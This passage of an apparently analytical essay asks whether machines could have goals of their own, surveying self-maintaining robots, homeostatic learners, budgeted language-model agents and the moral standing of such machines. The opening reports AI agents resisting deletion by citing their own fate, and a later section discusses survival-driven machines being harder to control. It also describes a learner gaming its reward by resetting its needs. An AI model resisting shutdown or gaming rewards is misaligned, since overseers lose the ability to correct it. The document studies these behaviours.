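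The reason for the behaviour matters to anyone who wants to prevent it. Threatening agents with a restriction instead of deletion reduced the resistance in which they cited their own fate, but not the resistance in which they cited the task. Resistance citing the task roughly halved when the work was less likely to fail without the agent. For the coding agent with the clinic's notes, the obvious thing to try is keeping a second copy of the notes.

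## What would a machine need to have goals of its own, and what would follow?

On the organisational account, the billing agent has no goal of its own because it doesn't make or repair what it runs on and loses nothing if the work goes badly. This suggests what an engineer would have to change. A machine would need to meet three conditions:

1. It makes its own constraints. The structures that steer its processes depend on one another, and its own activity keeps producing or repairing them.
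2. It can perish. Its parts would decay if it stopped maintaining them.
3. It adjusts its activity to its prospects. It acts differently when it is heading for breakdown than when it is safe.

Some defenders of the account would require only the first two conditions for a machine merely to have a goal, and the third for anything to be better or worse for it. The conditions must also hold for the same system. A hospital monitor responds when a patient is in danger, but the patient is the one who might die. None of the conditions requires a mind. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against treating goal-directedness as conscious intention or reducing it to a target that a designer assigns.

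Researchers have tried to build systems that meet some of these conditions. Roughly in order of how far they get:

| System | Makes its own constraints | Can perish | Adjusts to its prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a blockchain | No | Only by a programmed rule | No |
| Robots that take in parts | Replaces parts but makes none | Comes apart, but its parts last | No, people steer it |
| Learners with internal needs | No | Only by a programmed rule, if at all | Yes |
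| Language-model agents on a budget | Only its notes | Only by a programmed rule | Yes |
| Dusty plasmas | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Bacterium with synthetic DNA | Yes | Yes | To some extent |

### Paying to exist

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so that no single owner can secretly alter it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a small neural network that runs on an ordinary computer and registers each step on a test version of the Solana blockchain. A secret key determines the network's 416 weights, and the blockchain rejects any step by a network with different weights. This partly settles which thing is the agent, which was unclear for the billing agent. But whoever runs the computer can still halt or seize the agent.

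A program deducts 10,000 units of currency from the agent's account at each step and blocks further steps once the balance falls to 10,000,000. Over 168 steps, the balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000, leaving enough for 32 more. When Suzuki drained another agent's account, the blockchain rejected that agent's next step.

The agent earned none of this money, which was worthless test currency supplied by its operator. Its balance didn't affect its behaviour either. A related version had internal drives, including one called "energy", but this number wasn't connected to the account. Suzuki accepts that the agent lacks an intrinsic norm, because to have one it would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm. A halting rule imposed from outside can't do that for the agent, any more than it can for a coin-operated telescope that stops when the money runs out.

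### Robots that take in parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that change their own bodies. The robots are made of 28-centimetre bars that have a magnet at each end and can extend by about half their length. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three bars joined to form a triangle and three others formed a star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. It then picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another experiment, a robot dropped a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it had found.

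Replacing a dead part is closer to metabolism than paying a fee is. But people made every bar, from more than $200 worth of materials. The robot imports constraints that it would have to make itself to achieve closure, like the simplified bacterium that takes in finished lipids. It also isn't precarious in the way a cell is. Its bars detach from each other when their batteries run low only because the researchers programmed them to, and each bar stays intact until someone recharges it.

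People controlled the robots by keyboard in all the physical experiments, so the robots didn't decide when to drop a bar or pick one up. The researchers also simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The bars formed the shape that comes before the tetrahedron in 44% of the runs, but they never formed the tetrahedron. Wyder told Columbia Engineering that truly autonomous robots must both think for themselves and physically sustain themselves. By that standard, these robots have begun to meet only the second requirement.

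### Machines with needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves by keeping their internal states within safe limits, as living bodies do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour.

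Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns part of this idea into a training method. A designer chooses some internal variables, such as temperature and battery charge, and a best value for each. The "drive" measures how far the variables are from those values. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains, the learner's reward is proportional to the fall in drive at each step:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

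Here β is a constant. Under this formula, a robot with a low battery gets a reward for recharging. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests weighting the internal variables so heavily that success at a task can't make up for a serious internal failure. It describes these variables as encoding the machine's own integrity, but the designer still chooses them and their safe ranges, as a householder sets a thermostat.

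In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when a learner can satisfy its needs without doing anything useful. The learner had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It also had needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs, it could also take an action that satisfied every need at once by resetting it to zero. Learners mastered the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

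Resetting the needs could never earn much. Over n steps, the rewards add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

The drive starts at 0.75 and can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed 0.75 however often the learner resets its needs. Metoyer calculated that completing the task would earn more than this on every layout checked. The best strategy was to reset the needs once or twice and also complete the task, but the learners didn't find it and kept acting almost at random. Subtracting 0.1 for each reset was enough to make them learn the task in every run.

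Metoyer presents this as a failure of learning and makes no claim about evolved drives. But it also shows how a programmed need differs from an animal's. A drug that removed an animal's hunger would not stop it from starving, because hunger is only a sign that the body lacks food. The number in Metoyer's learner doesn't track any real shortage, so setting it to zero leaves the learner needing nothing.

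A machine's needs matter more if the machine is vulnerable. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defines vulnerability as a vicious circle in which a system's poor condition makes it harder for the system to improve that condition. A robot whose motors weakened as its battery drained would be vulnerable, because it might become too weak to reach the charger.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, simulated a "mortal" agent whose damage carries over from one encounter to the next. It learned which ways of speaking made a partner more willing to protect it. When the researchers reset its body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent survived. Chen and Chen call an artificial system precarious if its condition can deteriorate, depends partly on what it does and affects its later behaviour. Their agent meets this definition,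 but only because a program lowers a number that stands for its health.

In the early 2000s, Di Paolo simulated robots that steered towards lights using artificial neurons whose connections changed whenever the neurons became too active or not active enough. When he swapped a robot's left and right light sensors, it at first steered away from lights. This pushed its neurons out of their normal range, so their connections kept changing, and some of the robots eventually learned to find lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors before.

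Such a robot maintains a pattern of activity rather than a body, which makes it more like a habit than a cell. Barandiaran and Rama think that norms can come from a network of goals and skills that presuppose one another, and that an error is a failure of coordination within the network. For example, babies sometimes keep reaching for the place where they have often found a toy, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere, so the practised reach no longer fits the goal of getting the toy. A robot with such a network might have norms that didn't depend on its batteries. In Di Paolo's robots, though, simulated evolution had connected the neurons' normal range with finding lights, and leaving that range didn't damage the robot.

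### Trying to earn a living

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) moved from simulations to the internet. It gave six language-model agents long-term memories, online accounts and ways to receive money, but no assigned task. Each call to a language model cost money, and an agent would "die" if its budget ran out. The agents wrote notes about who they were and how they should act, and read these notes each time they woke up.

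The agents did adjust to their circumstances. When mass posting attracted little interest, they switched to writing things that only they could write. But with a starting balance of $600, none earned enough to survive, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On the 85th day, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents. This was the first money any of them had earned independently, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

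Masumori and colleagues also measured how often the agents posted messages when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. These messages became much more common, but mainly after the researchers deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these changes from behaviour that arose by itself. They also report that the language models were much worse at finding ways to support themselves than at solving problems people gave them.

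People created the agents' accounts, fixed their failures and supplied nearly all their money. The agents rewrote their own notes, which affected what they did next, but they did nothing to make their models or computers. If an agent's budget ran out, the calls to its model would stop but its notes would remain, so a later payment could start it again.

### Plasmas and synthetic cells

Some materials, unlike the parts of these machines, lose their structure as soon as energy stops flowing through them. One example is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas that contains fine grains of dust. The grains repel one another, but the charged particles streaming past can also draw them together into strings and spirals. According to *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), the spirals channel the stream that holds them together. If the stream stops, the grains scatter.

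This is real precariousness, and the spirals do help to maintain themselves. But a single kind of constraint that supports itself isn't closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense, and it makes the plasma more like a candle flame than a cell. In the laboratory, people also supply the voltage and the flow of gas. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that a plasma adjusts to its prospects because it changes shape as conditions vary. But ice also changes when a room warms, so they would need to show that the plasma's changes tend to preserve it.

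They don't claim that dusty plasmas are alive. They also tried out their proposed measures of closure and related properties on computer models of two other systems, one of which maintains itself while the other is merely driven from outside. Two of the three measures separated the systems in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted, so they claim no measured result about closure. (Chemically driven oil droplets, which they mention as a precedent, can move along chemical gradients as bacteria do, but don't rebuild themselves.)

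Synthetic cells, which some biologists try to build from separate molecules, come closer to meeting the conditions. In 2020, Christophe Danelon's group in Delft reported on tiny fatty bubbles containing genes, ribosomes and enzymes. The ribosomes used the genes to make further enzymes, which made lipids that joined the bubbles' membranes. This reproduces one part of the simplified bacterium's loop, but the ribosomes came ready-made from real bacteria.

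Other biologists start with a living cell. In 2016, researchers at Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes. They designed its DNA, made it chemically and put it into a cell of a related species. The resulting bacteria make their own ribosomes, enzymes and membranes, and the population doubles about every three hours. They need a rich broth that includes fats they can't make, but many organisms also depend on their surroundings for nutrients they can't make.

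If any organism has a goal of its own, these bacteria presumably do, although people wrote their DNA. Human design therefore doesn't rule out an intrinsic goal. But the researchers started with a working cell instead of building one from scratch, and most people would call the result an organism rather than a machine.

### Does a simulated metabolism put anything at stake?

Suppose a computer simulated every molecule in one of these bacteria. The simulated cell would make simulated ribosomes and membranes, and it would break down if it stopped making them. Whether the simulated cell has anything at stake depends on whether organisation alone is enough for a goal.

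Hinrichs and colleagues think that simulating a self-maintaining system isn't enough to give a machine goals of its own. Someone could pause the simulation for a year and continue from the same state, whereas a plasma can't survive even briefly without its flow of energy. They also cite Alexander Lerchner's argument that a computer modelling such a system moves to the next step because voltages cross thresholds, not because anything threatens to fall apart. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) similarly holds that a machine with nothing at stake can at best simulate adaptation.

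Being able to pause a simulated cell and restart it later doesn't by itself show that the cell has nothing at stake. Clinics freeze human embryos for years, and many continue to develop after thawing, but an embryo still needs food and oxygen while it is growing. A simulated cell might likewise have needs only while the program is running.

A better argument concerns what keeps the simulated cell in existence. In the earlier simulation, ribosomes and enzymes decayed only because the program subtracted some of each every minute. Nobody can remove decay from a real cell, but if a programmer deleted that rule, the simulated ribosomes and enzymes would last indefinitely without maintenance. The computer's memory does the physical work of preserving the numbers that represent them, and the simulated enzymes do none of it.

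People who think organisation is enough can reply that a real cell doesn't make the laws of chemistry either. Under those laws, its parts last only because they keep producing one another, and the same is true of the simulated cell under the rules of its program. A real organism also replaces much of its material during its life, so its goal can't depend on having particular atoms.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, also study goals across different materials. They define a goal as a preferred state towards which a system moves, and focus mainly on how flexibly the system gets there. For example, a small tube in a newt's kidney normally has a wall of eight to ten cells in cross-section, but if researchers make the cells enormous, a single cell bends round to form the same tube. By this definition, both the simulated bacterium and a thermostat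 can have goals, so the definition doesn't settle whether anything is at stake for either.

The organisational account seems to favour the view that the simulation has no intrinsic goal, because the simulated cell doesn't make the chips and memory that do the physical work. One could extend closure to patterns of information, but closure would then no longer rest on the physical need for upkeep that made survival look like the cell's own goal.

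Hinrichs and colleagues accept that life might use materials other than carbon, provided that energy keeps flowing through them. A factory on the moon, for example, could mine its own ore, build its own solar panels, replace its worn-out chips and cut back production when power runs low. If its parts would decay without this work, it would meet all three conditions, even though computer programs controlled it.

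Hinrichs and colleagues say that their view would be wrong if an ordinary digital system reached human-level cognition without using a prohibitive amount of energy. That would be good evidence that cognition doesn't need the organisation they describe. But it wouldn't show that anything was at stake for the system, because a machine can be good at thinking without needing to think in order to keep existing.

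### Would such a machine matter morally?

The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own. A tree feels nothing, but drought is bad for it, because its activities are directed at growing, surviving and reproducing. Taylor thought the claim that organisms have moral standing needed further support, so he added that humans belong to the same community of life as other organisms, that all of them depend on one another, and that there is no good reason to consider humans superior. He thought anyone who accepted this outlook would respect every organism for its own sake. He excluded ordinary machines because their goals come from people, but he allowed that artificial intelligence might one day have a good of its own.

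John Basl, who developed some of his arguments with Ronald Sandler, thinks that Taylor's view would extend to machines much sooner than that. His argument is roughly this:

1. If drought is bad for a tree that feels nothing, something must explain why.
2. The best explanation is that natural selection gave the tree's parts their goals, and that whatever frustrates those goals is bad for the tree.
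3. People also select artefacts for what they do, so by the same reasoning artefacts have goals and a good of their own.
4. But nobody wrongs a can opener by letting it rust.
5. So having a good of this kind is not enough for moral standing, and it doesn't give trees moral standing either.

A defender of the organisational account can reject the second step. If the tree's good comes from the way it maintains itself, a can opener has no good of its own. But the same difficulty arises with the factory on the moon, which would have a good of its own on this account, as might a rainforest. Many people would think it wasteful to shut down a factory that worked perfectly, but would find it hard to believe that this wronged the factory. Someone who agrees with Taylor could accept that it did, and reply that people also find it hard to believe they can wrong moss.

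Others think that only felt experience gives a being moral standing. Peter Singer, for example, argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view, the factory has no moral standing, even though it has a goal, unless it also feels something.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests why having goals of one's own and having feelings might go together. In his theory, the brain keeps the body alive partly by predicting signals from inside it, and emotions are based on these predictions. He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, perhaps even on metabolism, and that greater intelligence alone won't make a computer conscious. If he is right, a machine that maintained itself as organisms do would be a better candidate for consciousness than the billing agent, however intelligent the agent was.

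Every being we know to be conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system made of living cells, so we can't tell from these examples whether life itself is necessary for consciousness. Life doesn't seem to be sufficient, since bacteria maintain themselves without showing any clear sign of feeling. A machine could therefore meet all three conditions and still have no experiences. Man and Damasio hope their machines would have equivalents of feeling. If these were real feelings, a designer who gave a robot a need it could never satisfy might be making it suffer.

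A machine with survival as its own goal could also be harder to control. If its goal were to continue existing after its work was done, a second copy of the clinic's notes wouldn't meet that goal. Masumori and colleagues suggest that dependence on people might make such machines safer, and they report no harmful attempts by their agents to gain resources or escape control. But they could halt any agent at any time, and they say their experiment doesn't guarantee safety.

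There may be little practical reason to take these risks. Man and Damasio expect that a need to survive would help machines cope with a wider range of environments, but in Metoyer's experiment a need that the learner could reset made it worse at its task. The billing agent could also work for four days without any stake in its own survival.
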